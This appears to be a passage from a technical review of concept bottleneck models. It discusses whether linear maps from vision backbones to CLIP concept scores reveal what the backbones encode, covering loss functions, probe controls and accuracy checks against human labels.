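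During training, an image is sometimes cropped to one of its boxes and labeled with only that box's concept. Cropping made little difference to accuracy on the bird dataset, which was 75.7% without it and at best 75.8% with it. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* points out that the boxes ground only the labels, not the trained layer's predictions.

The detector's labels also depend on the image's class. Suppose the language model lists "a red head" for the red-headed woodpecker but not for the cardinal. The detector is then never run for that concept on pictures of cardinals, so they all get a 0, even when the red head is visible. An output trained on these labels can lower its loss by detecting the species instead of the red head. CLIP's scores don't depend on an image's class label.

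Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against the human labels for the bird photographs. At a confidence threshold of 0.15, it found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of its detections were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.20 lowered the share of concepts it found to 87% and left the share of correct detections almost unchanged.

Changing the target also affects how explanations read. In the label-free bird classifier, 23% of the top five reasons for a decision were absences, such as "NOT dark wingtips". With the detector's labels, the figure was 0.6%. One likely reason is that when a yes-or-no concept is rare, its absence is close to the average and contributes little to a decision, whereas CLIP's scores can fall well below their average. The new model also used only about five concepts per class, which may have lowered the figure.

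Human raters slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to those of the label-free bottleneck, giving them an average score of 3.33 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, uses both kinds of loss in one model, chosen according to the type of target. It trains a concept layer for images with binary cross-entropy on yes-or-no labels from OWLv2, another detector. It trains a second layer, for text, with a cosine-cubed loss on continuous similarity scores from a language model. This version of the cosine-cubed loss compares all the concept scores of one text, so it trains the layer to pick out the concepts that best fit that text, whereas the original compares one concept's scores over all images.

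Binary cross-entropy treats each concept separately. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises this because some concepts exclude each other, and proposes a loss that pushes the scores of an image's positive concepts above those of its negative ones. The positive concepts are those associated with the image's class, so this target depends even more on the class label than the detector's does.

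### The objectives side by side

In the table, "ignores" means that a change of this kind in the map's output leaves the loss the same.

| Objective | Target | Data needed | Ignores | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on vectors (text-to-concept) | CLIP's image vector | Unlabelled images | Nothing | Whatever the features can't predict linearly |
| Squared error on scores | A column of P | Unlabelled images and a concept list | Nothing | The same, and each new phrase needs its own fit |
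| Squared error on cosines (LG-CAV) | CLIP's scores, rescaled to the backbone's range | Probe images for each concept, plus labelled examples in the full version | The length of the concept direction | The original level and scale, and images with middling scores |
| Cosine-cubed (label-free bottleneck) | The pattern of a column of P | Unlabelled images and a concept list | Level and scale | Accuracy in the middle of the range |
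| Cross-entropy on class names | The image's class | Images with class labels | The length of the aligned vector | Differences between images of the same class |
| Binary cross-entropy (VLG-CBM) | A detector's yes or no | Images with class labels and a concept list for each class | Nothing | Degrees of resemblance, and visible concepts missing from the class's list |

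## Whether the map reads the backbone or substitutes for it

Under any training objective, a good fit to CLIP's scores suggests that the backbone already contained the concept and the map only made it readable, but the map may instead have built the scores from features that represent something else.

### From fit to content

The argument for reading is that the map receives only the backbone's features, so it has no other source of information about the image. It is linear, so it can only weight and add those features. It also works on images it wasn't trained on, so it hasn't just memorised the answers. On this argument, the information must already have been in the features. Moayeri and colleagues reason similarly, writing that a simple affine map "minimally changes the content" of a representation and concluding that backbones learn far more concepts than their training requires.

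The map takes only features as input, so two images with identical features get identical scores, even if CLIP scores them differently. But training chooses the weighted sum of features that best matches CLIP's "stripes" scores on the training images, and the name "stripes" also comes from CLIP. An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how little the features constrain the name. They cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a small layer trained to turn every digit into the next one, so that a 7 came out as an 8. At the later layers, this worked as well as the original classifier, although nothing in the features of a 7 means "8".

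Even a linear map is fairly flexible, because it has 2,048 adjustable weights for each concept. Language researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same everywhere the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. ELMo was not trained on the random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

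A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call this 26-point difference the probe's *selectivity*. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but much higher on the random ones (92.8%). This supports keeping the map linear, but the linear probe's 71.2% on random tags shows that a linear map can also memorise a great deal.

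The matching control for concept scores would give each ImageNet class a random "stripes" score and fit the map to that. Since a linear map from ResNet-50's features can fit almost any set of class averages, it would probably learn these meaningless scores quite well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence pointed the other way. A classifier is trained to encode the class in its features, so random scores tied to classes are easy to learn from them. Low selectivity therefore leaves it unclear what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in a review of the method. It doesn't show that a concept is missing.

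Testing on new images rules out the possibility that the map memorised its training images, but not that it relies on correlations in the training data, because the new images usually come from the same dataset. If nearly all the striped animals in one half of a dataset are zebras, the same is true of the other half.

A good fit shows that the features contain something that predicts CLIP's score on images of this kind, but it doesn't show whether that something is the concept.

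### A backbone that knows only zebras and horses

A map can fit CLIP's scores for a concept well even when the backbone does not encode that concept. Suppose a backbone distinguishes zebras from horses only by their upright manes, so that its features amount to a single number with one value for every zebra and another for every horse. Suppose also that the dataset contains equal numbers of each animal, and that CLIP's scores for "stripes" average 0.28 on the zebras and 0.20 on the horses, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class.

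The best the map can do is to predict 0.28 for every zebra and 0.20 for every horse. Each class average is 0.04 from the overall mean of 0.24, so

variance between classes = 0.04² = 0.0016

variance within classes = 0.02² = 0.0004

R² = 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0004) = 0.8

The cosine-cubed similarity is lower but still passes. After standardising, the map's output is 1 for zebras and −1 for horses, and cubing changes neither. CLIP's standardised scores, z, average 0.89 for zebras and −0.89 for horses, with a variance of 0.2 within each class. If the spread within each class follows a normal distribution, then

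average of output³ × z³ = 0.89³ + 3 × 0.89 × 0.2 = 1.25

average of z⁶ = 3.99

cosine-cubed similarity = 1.25 / √3.99 = 0.63

The label-free bottleneck discards outputs below 0.45, so it would keep this one and call it "stripes".

Painting stripes on a horse raises its CLIP score, but the map still gives the horse 0.20 because it relies on the mane, which hasn't changed. This mistake would barely affect the results of an ordinary test. If one in a hundred test images were a painted horse, with an average CLIP score of 0.28, R² would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77, even though the map would miss the stripes on every one.

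The same backbone would also appear to encode many other concepts. CLIP probably scores zebras higher than horses for "black and white" and "savanna" too, and lower for "saddle". A projection layer trained on all four phrases would produce the same number for each, up to scale and sign.

Real backbones have thousands of features and many classes, so the confusion is rarely this complete. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes deliberately built to exploit spurious correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary concept probes. Human labels don't always reveal the problem either. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels, so a backbone that encoded only the species could in principle contain enough information to predict every attribute correctly.

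### Predictable, separate or used

"The backbone knows about stripes" can mean several things, and the zebra example satisfies only the weakest of them.

| Claim | Meaning | Zebra and horse backbone | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is predictable | Some weighted sum of the features follows CLIP's score | Yes | A good fit on new images |
| The concept has its own encoding | Adding stripes changes the features in a consistent way, whatever the animal | No | Images in which stripes vary and the rest stays the same |
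| The classifier uses the concept | Adding or removing stripes can change the predicted class | No | An intervention, followed by a new prediction |

A backbone can encode a concept separately without using it. ResNet-50, for example, might encode the colour of the sky but give it almost no weight in any class. The accuracy of a concept bottleneck doesn't show whether any of the three claims is true, because Schmalwasser and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from random projections as from learned concepts.

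### Testing for a separate encoding

An easy improvement is to evaluate the map within each class. In the zebra example, the map explains none of the variation among zebras or among horses. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper trains new probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other, so the probes detect more than position.

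For CLIP scores, one would shuffle the "stripes" column among images of the same class and refit the map. The zebra backbone would still reach an R² of 0.8 on the shuffled scores, which would show that class information alone is enough to produce that fit.

Some evidence suggests that the map captures more than class. Among lobster images, the aligner of Moayeri and colleagues gave the uncooked ones the lowest scores for "red food", which a map that detected only lobsters couldn't have done. They also found that, for a ResNet trained without labels, the images within a class that scored lowest for "in a tree" had no tree in them. However, these are a few pictures chosen for display, and a within-class R² for each concept would be more informative. CLIP-Dissect also correctly named a heron neuron using pictures without herons, which suggests that backbones and CLIP agree on more than class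 membership.

Even a map that fits well within classes could be relying on something correlated with the concept. For example, zebras photographed from the side show more stripes than zebras facing the camera, but they also show more leg, so the map could be predicting the stripes score from the legs. Ruling this out requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses such pairs for several concepts, including the number of objects in a picture. Subtracting one image's features from its partner's gives the change the concept makes. If the concept has a direction of its own, these changes should point the same way more often than the differences between random pairs do. In classifiers trained with labels, the changes passed this test within one kind of picture, such as dots or fingers, but only sometimes between kinds. In CLIP,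 they passed in almost every case.

This is a problem for linear maps in particular. CLIP has roughly one direction for "three", and a linear map matches it to one direction in the backbone. But the backbone may have one direction for three dots and another for three fingers. The matched direction is then a compromise that suits the training images, and the map's output will look more orderly than the backbone's own encoding.

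The zebra example is also a reason to test each output on the other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this with linear probes on two small language models. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and no better than chance on unrelated ones, as one would expect if the models encode the concepts separately. The "stripes" output of a projection layer should likewise not help predict whether an image contains a saddle. The test needs images in which stripes and saddles vary independently, which they don't in ordinary photographs of zebras and horses.

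### Testing for use

Researchers have long tested what a model uses by slightly changing its features. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors and measured how sensitive a model's output is to a small change in its features along a concept's direction.

Canizales and colleagues map the backbone's features to CLIP's space, erase a concept there completely, map the result back and run the backbone's own final layer on it. If the prediction changes, they count the concept as necessary. They also look for small sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all the others on the list are erased. In one of their examples, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction for images of ships.

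The method depends on features changing little when they are mapped to CLIP's space and back. Canizales and colleagues checked this with readouts they trained on human-tagged images. On one set of images, the ResNet18 readout for "horns" averaged 0.77. The round trip alone lowered it to 0.65. Erasing "horns" during the round trip lowered it to 0.42, while erasing "wings" lowered it only to 0.61. The erasure was therefore incomplete but roughly specific to "horns". For VGG19, the round trip alone lowered the average from 0.99 to 0.44, so a changed prediction might be due to the maps rather than the erased concept.

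Erasing a direction also can't reveal that the map has misnamed it. The zebra backbone has only one direction, which the map calls "stripes" although it encodes manes. Erasing it would remove the difference between zebras and horses and change some predictions, so one would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on stripes. Painting stripes on the horse avoids this mistake because it changes the image itself and doesn't rely on the map's names.

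*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of intervention on OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text and produces text. The method fits a linear regression from the model's internal activations to CLIP's scores for up to 20,000 English words at once, then measures how sensitive the model's answer is to each resulting direction.

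They first fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on drawings of simple shapes and varied how closely each visual feature, such as square or circle, was associated with the label. Because they drew the pictures themselves, they could change a feature and record the true effect on the model's answer. The correlation between the sensitivities and the true effects was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed on the other two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom.

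In a harder test, a misleading feature had a strong negative correlation with the label during fine-tuning but a positive one in the images used for the analysis. Another feature correlated positively with the label in both. In 92% of 60 runs, the method correctly identified the misleading feature as counting against the label. A simpler method, which compares the model's outputs with CLIP's scores and ignores the activations, did so in 18%.

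This is the clearest evidence so far that a map trained on CLIP's scores can help reveal what another model does. The regression was trained on pictures with the wrong correlation, but it still found directions distinct enough for the model's own gradients to give the right answer. Two things limit how far the result carries over to an ordinary backbone. OpenFlamingo takes in images through a CLIP encoder, so its activations are probably easier to map to CLIP's scores than an ImageNet classifier's. The drawings are also much simpler than photographs.

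The names were less reliable than the directions. For the drawings of striped and solid rectangles, the expected concept names had no significant effect, and Janizek and colleagues used "bars" and "cube" instead. For photographs of skin lesions, the method identified "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) as important. The images that scored highest for both showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When Janizek and colleagues added ink marks to generated pictures of skin, the model's outputs changed in the conditions where the method had predicted an effect. The model did use what the directions represented, but the names drawn from CLIP's vocabulary were wrong. Janizek and colleagues recommend the method for generating hypotheses that people then check.

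### What the digit and colour results rule out

Moayeri and colleagues found that most aligned backbones were close to chance on handwritten digits, where CLIP did better, and that most named plain colours more accurately than CLIP. These results don't fit the idea that the map simply transfers CLIP's abilities, because every aligned backbone would then share CLIP's strengths and weaknesses.

The colour result is the stronger evidence. A patch of blue contains no object, so the map can't infer the colour from an object's class and has to use the backbone's response to the colour itself. CLIP provides the link between that response and the word "blue", which the map learned from photographs. The main weakness is the very small number of patches.

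The failure on digits is harder to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the backbones may not encode what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use for classifying ImageNet. But the aligner was also trained on ImageNet, where few of the differences between CLIP's image vectors have to do with digits. The features might therefore separate a 3 from an 8 well, but in a direction that the aligner did not learn to use. A linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled digits would distinguish the two explanations. If it succeeded, the features would contain the information and the aligner would be failing to map it.

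These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but they don't show how much the backbone contributes to any one concept's score. For example, a backbone could encode "blue" itself while its "stripes" score came entirely from detecting zebras.

### Measuring the backbone's share

A basic control is to fit the same map to an untrained backbone with the same architecture but random weights. Its features still depend on the image, so the map will have some predictive power. Random mixtures of pixels retain a good deal of information about colour and brightness, so this baseline is probably much higher for "blue" than for "horns". The trained backbone's contribution to each concept is the improvement over that concept's baseline.

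Nobody appears to have published this control with CLIP's scores as the target. The closest experiment maps to a language model instead. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) trained a linear map from a frozen image encoder to the input of GPT-J, a frozen language model, so that GPT-J would write captions. It compared CLIP's image encoder with NFRN50 (a ResNet trained on ImageNet classes), BEIT (a transformer trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images) and an untrained NFRN50.

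The table's animal column gives the share of captions that name the right animal in photographs of 50 species. CIDEr-D measures how well captions match those written by people. In the question test, GPT-J's prompt began with four worked examples.

| Image encoder | Right animal (%) | Caption quality (CIDEr-D) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| NFRN50 | 43 | 28.5 | 39.2 |
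| BEIT | 13 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Untrained NFRN50 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 37.4 |
| No image | – | – | 37.0 |

The animal column is good evidence that a linear map depends on what the backbone has learned, because the map and GPT-J were no help without a trained encoder. The question column shows why the control is necessary. Without the last two rows, 39.2% would look like a success for NFRN50, but GPT-J can answer almost as many questions by guessing from the wording.

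The results also reflect how the encoders were trained. With BEIT, the captions seldom named the right animal, but the animals they named resembled the right ones, sharing an average of 62% of their listed properties, such as claws or stripes. The figure was 68% for NFRN50's mistakes and 59% for CLIP's. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT fine-tuned to classify images, its caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. BEIT seems to encode what animals look like without grouping them by name, and training on class labels seems to add that grouping. This is both encouraging and worrying for concept scores, because a map fitted to a classifier's features can rely on clean class information when the features don't encode the concept itself.

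Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar control by aligning several backbones to the same CLIP. The target and the training images were the same each time, so any difference in the results must come from the backbones. For example, the ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes recognized handwritten digits better than the others, and CLIP can't be the reason. Results shared by all the backbones are ambiguous, since they could come from CLIP, from the training images or from something that every backbone learned.

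A backbone can fit CLIP's scores best without encoding a concept best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They say this may be because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. Similarly, a backbone that separates classes unusually cleanly could predict CLIP's scores more accurately than other backbones.

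Huang and colleagues mapped a single backbone, ResNet-18, to several CLIP models, and the choice of CLIP model barely changed concept accuracy. Comparing the concept directions themselves, or the scores they produce on new images, would be more informative. If the "stripes" scores changed a lot with the choice of CLIP model, they would reflect CLIP more than the backbone.

Agreement between the two maps would be harder to interpret. Suppose two CLIP models have the averages and spread of the zebra example, but their scores within each class are unrelated. The two sets of CLIP scores then correlate at 0.8, yet the two maps produce exactly the same output up to scale, because the backbone provides only one number. Perfect agreement would show that the output doesn't depend on the quirks of one CLIP model, but both maps would still be detecting manes under the label "stripes". Finding that out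 would require testing them on the painted horse.

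## How accurate the copied concept scores are

A map that detects manes under the label "stripes" also gives some images the wrong score, such as the painted horse. Comparing the scores with human judgements of the images can reveal these mistakes, along with any that the map copied from CLIP.

### Ratings of the strongest images

The most favourable evidence comes from a study that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of the 4,505 outputs of their ImageNet projection layer, three raters judged on a five-point scale whether the concept's name matched the ten validation images with the highest values. Raters also judged the 2,048 neurons of the ResNet-50 backbone in the same way, using names from CLIP-Dissect.

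The trained outputs averaged 3.91 and the neurons 3.65. Raters agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings for the outputs and 65.2% for the neurons. Four of the researchers then rated 100 of each without knowing which model they came from. They scored both lower but also preferred the trained outputs, 3.66 to 3.30. Names drawn at random averaged 2.61 in the earlier CLIP-Dissect study, so an advantage of 0.26 is larger than it looks on a five-point scale.

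A second task compared explanations of 350 correct predictions. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. About 64% of answers favoured the bottleneck over an ordinary ResNet-50 whose neurons were named by CLIP-Dissect. But raters judged which explanation was more reasonable, and they could find "a red head" reasonable for a red-headed woodpecker even when the image didn't show its head.

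The first task shares the weakness of CLIP-Dissect's ratings, since ten images are only 0.02% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 show stripes, and an output ranks ten of the striped images first and all other images in random order. Every rater would strongly agree with the name "stripes", but the output's AUC, the chance that it ranks a striped image above an unstriped one, would be (10 × 1 + 490 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.51.

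Real outputs are unlikely to be that lopsided, but the cosine-cubed loss pushes them in this direction, and raters never saw the images with middling scores, which the final layer also uses. The trained outputs also benefit because the filter had already dropped the concepts that matched CLIP worst, and because raters would accept an output that detected only zebras as "stripes", since its ten strongest images would all be striped.

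### A comparison with human labels

Debole and colleagues checked concept scores over whole test sets, using three datasets in which the true concepts are known:

- **Shapes3d** contains computer-drawn scenes of a single object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities with 39 labelled attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs". The task is to predict the gender recorded for the person.
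- **CUB**, the bird collection, has 112 attributes and 200 species.

Every model had to use these attributes as its concept list, so each score had a right answer. The researchers also switched off the label-free method's filters, which would otherwise have removed some concepts.

They began with CLIP's own scores, turning them into yes-or-no answers by fitting a weight and a threshold for each concept to human labels from part of the test set. This favours CLIP, because the fit can even reverse a score that is higher when the concept is absent. On Shapes3d, where only one colour can be right, they took the highest-scoring option in each group.

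Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that get a "yes". On Shapes3d, CLIP's precision was 0.32 and its recall was 0.30. That is poor for solid colours and simple shapes, though a random choice among ten colours would be right only a tenth of the time. CLIP's precision and recall were 0.58 and 0.65 on CelebA, and 0.53 and 0.58 on CUB, a dataset of bird images. These are macro averages, which usually give "yes" and "no" equal weight. If so, random guessing would get a recall of 0.5, only slightly below CLIP's recall on CUB.

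Other sources of labels did well on different datasets. Grounding DINO, the detector behind VLG-CBM, reached 0.97 and 0.90 on CUB but a precision of only 0.18 on Shapes3d. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, was the best of the three on CelebA, with 0.69 and 0.67.

Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks and measured three properties of their concept scores besides accuracy.

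*Leakage* is class information that a concept's true value wouldn't provide. The test sorts the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. It trains one linear classifier on the human labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the class better, they contain something extra. With F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as the measure of success,

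gap(ℓ) = F1 from the model's scores − F1 from the human labels

LEAK = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) over all ℓ, divided by (1 − average F1 from the human labels)

A value of 0 means that the scores never beat the human labels, and 1 is the maximum. In a check with simulated data, random concepts had a value of 0.02, while concepts made from the class label plus a little noise had a value of 0.96.

*Disentanglement* measures whether each score is about one thing. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicts every human-labelled concept from all the model's scores. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of score i's usefulness that goes to predicting concept j, and there are k concepts, then

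Dᵢ = 1 + Σ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ, summed over all concepts j

A score that helps predict only one concept gets 1, and a score that helps predict all of them equally gets 0. With four concepts, a score that helps predict only two, and both equally, gets 0.5.

*Impurity* accounts for concepts that really do go together, such as makeup and lipstick. It compares the pattern of usefulness with the pattern one gets by predicting the human labels from each other. A value of 0 means the two patterns are the same.

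The table compares three sources of concept scores. The "raw CLIP" model is Language in a Bottle, which feeds CLIP's scores directly into the final layer without a separate backbone.

| Dataset | Concept scores from | Class F1 | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Training on human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3d | Raw CLIP | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
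| Shapes3d | Label-free bottleneck | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | Training on human labels | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Raw CLIP | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | Label-free bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CUB | Training on human labels | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| CUB | Raw CLIP | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CUB | Label-free bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

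On Shapes3d, the label-free bottleneck finds red pills with an F1 of 0.96, although CLIP is unreliable about colour, size and shape in these pictures. On CelebA, the bottleneck predicts the class better than the model trained on human labels, but its concepts are much less disentangled.

The leakage figures need careful interpretation. Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts classes badly will show little leakage, and raw CLIP on CUB is such a model. The label-free bottleneck's leakage of 0.01 on CUB probably has another cause. If all birds of a species share the same labels, as in the version of CUB that Koh and colleagues prepared, the human labels identify the species so well that the model's concept scores can hardly do better. The highest leakage in the study, 0.99, came from a CelebA model trained on LLaVA's answers. Each question to LLaVA began by naming the image's class,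 so LLaVA could answer "wearing lipstick" from the person's gender.

### Two accuracy measures with similar names

Debole and colleagues also report a concept accuracy measure, AUC(C), which they describe as the area under the ROC curve, the same AUC as before, where guessing gives 0.5. But the label-free bottleneck's values are all below 0.5, at 0.31 on Shapes3d, 0.41 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB. Taken literally, 0.25 would mean that an image without the concept usually scores higher than an image with it, and that reversing every score would raise the AUC to 0.75.

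A later paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), suggests a simpler explanation. It reports the area under the ROC curve for the same methods on the same datasets, and most values are well above 0.5. The label-free bottleneck has almost identical class F1 and disentanglement in the two papers, so the models are probably the same or nearly the same.

| Dataset | Share of concept labels that are "yes" | AUC(C), earlier paper | ROC AUC, later paper |
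|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| CelebA | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| CUB | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The earlier values fit the area under a *precision-recall curve*, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for a "yes" changes. For random scores, this area is about equal to the share of images that have the concept. If the earlier paper used this measure, its 0.31 on Shapes3d is more than twice what guessing would get. The CelebA results for the model trained on human labels, 0.75 in the earlier paper and 0.93 in the later one, also fit this explanation. This is an inference, since the earlier paper describes only the area under the ROC curve, but it is far more plausible than concept scores that rank images in the wrong order on all three datasets.

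The concept scores are still weak by the ROC measure. On Shapes3d, an image with the concept outscores one without it 72% of the time, compared with 99% for the model trained on human labels. Moayeri and colleagues' aligner averaged 0.8, or 80%, on attributes of ordinary ImageNet photographs, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from Shapes3d's unusual images.

### Errors that come from CLIP

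Comparing the raw CLIP scores with human labels isolates the errors that exist before any map is learned. On Shapes3d, for example, Debole and colleagues found that the score for "green object" also varies with green floors, green walls, and lime floors, walls and objects. CLIP seems to detect that something in the picture is green without tying the colour to the object, so an explanation that cites "green object" could actually reflect a green wall. The same problem may have contributed when the aligner of Moayeri and colleagues mistook a truck for a ship, partly because of the blue sky.

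Negation is another likely source of error. On CelebA, "no beard" was among the most entangled concepts in both CLIP-based models, along with "goatee" and "smiling". This fits Moayeri and colleagues' observation that CLIP's text encoder often misses words like "not", since it would then encode "no beard" much like "beard". Entanglement alone doesn't prove this explanation, because the absence of a beard goes with many other attributes in photographs of celebrities, which could also entangle the score.

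Some errors depend on the kind of image. CLIP must have seen many captions with "red" and "blue", so Debole and colleagues suspect that it struggles on Shapes3d because computer-drawn scenes are unlike its training images. *Concepts Worth Having* includes a medical test on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven types of lesion and the task is to tell malignant from benign. For the lesion types, raw CLIP scores had an average ROC AUC of 0.57 and the label-free bottleneck had 0.56, both close to guessing.

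The concept list itself can contain errors. Even after filtering, the label-free bird model's list included "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. A photograph of a bird gives no basis for scoring these concepts, but CLIP scores them anyway, and the projection layer learns to reproduce those scores.

### Errors that the projection adds

On three of the four datasets in *Concepts Worth Having*, the label-free bottleneck's concept scores were about as accurate as raw CLIP's, which is what we would expect if the map only passed on CLIP's errors. Both had a ROC AUC of 0.72 on Shapes3d, and their AUCs were within 0.02 of each other on CelebA and the skin lesion dataset.

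This is weaker evidence of a good map than it appears, because the backbone may have been CLIP, which would make the task easier. The earlier paper used CLIP image encoders as the label-free backbone for Shapes3d and CelebA. The later paper describes an ImageNet ResNet-18 instead, but its results are nearly identical, which suggests the backbone didn't change.

CUB is the best test, since both papers used a ResNet-18 trained on its bird images. Raw CLIP had a ROC AUC of 0.66 on CUB, and the label-free bottleneck had 0.45. CLIP's mistakes can't account for the difference, because a layer that copied CLIP's scores faithfully, mistakes included, would also have had a ROC AUC near 0.66. One possible cause is the small number of training images, about 4,800 for a layer with several hundred weights per concept. Another is the decision to keep outputs that the filter would normally drop.

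The figure is also a little suspect. In the earlier paper, raw CLIP and the label-free bottleneck had the same AUC(C) on CUB (0.25) and almost the same disentanglement. An average below 0.5 is strange for outputs trained to follow scores that are better than chance. The result shows that a map from an independent backbone can lose accuracy, but one unexplained figure is a poor estimate of how much such maps usually lose.

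### Whether a backbone can correct CLIP

In principle, the copied scores could also be more accurate than CLIP's, because errors that the backbone's features don't predict tend to average out.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose CLIP's score for "a red head" averages 0.01 higher for red-headed species than for others, and scores for photographs within a species have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a photograph of a red-headed bird scores higher than one of a bird without a red head 64% of the time, which is close to CLIP's real accuracy on CUB.

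Suppose the backbone recognises each species perfectly and registers nothing else. The best map then gives every photograph its species' average score. With 24 training photographs per species, as in the CUB experiments, the standard deviation of that average is 0.02 / √24 = 0.004. The red-headed species then get the higher score 96% of the time.

Schmalwasser and colleagues saw such a correction when they trained outputs on randomly altered labels, but the outputs they trained on CLIP's scores stayed inaccurate. Averaging corrects CLIP's errors only where they differ between images with similar backbone features. If CLIP scores every cardinal too low for "a red head", perhaps because captions rarely mention a cardinal's head, the average will also be too low.

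The correction in the example also introduces an error, because a bird whose head is hidden gets the same high score as the rest of its species. Human labels that apply to whole species would not reveal this error.

The only sign of improvement in the published results is on CelebA, where the label-free bottleneck had a ROC AUC of 0.68 and raw CLIP had 0.66. The difference is small and was probably measured with a CLIP backbone, so it gives little reason to expect a backbone to correct errors in CLIP's scores in practice.

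### Adding a few hundred labelled images

*Concepts Worth Having* addresses errors in CLIP's concept scores by having people label a small number of images. Its method, VH-CBM, keeps CLIP's image vectors but doesn't rely on their similarity to phrases. It assumes that images with nearby vectors tend to share concepts, even when CLIP's score for a particular phrase is wrong.

For each concept, VH-CBM fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new image from labelled images close to it. The influence of one image on another depends on the distance between their vectors z and z′:

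K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

The constants α and ρ are fitted to the data. At a distance of ρ, the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. The model also estimates its uncertainty, which is high for images far from any labelled one.

Debole and colleagues began with 40 fully labelled images and added labels in five rounds. In each round, they drew 95 images and requested labels only for the concepts where the model's predictions were least certain. Each round added as many labels as 60 fully labelled images would have, bringing the total to the equivalent of 340. The table gives the average ROC AUC of the concept scores. "Ordinary bottleneck" means a ResNet-18 trained only on human concept labels.

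| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Raw CLIP | Label-free bottleneck | Ordinary bottleneck, same number of labels | VH-CBM with CLIP | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

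Most of the improvement comes from the labels. With the same number of labels and without CLIP, the ordinary bottleneck is far more accurate than the label-free one on all four datasets. The Gaussian process adds 0.08 on the skin lesions and the birds but only 0.01 on CelebA. Choosing the labels at random gave nearly the same results as choosing them by uncertainty.

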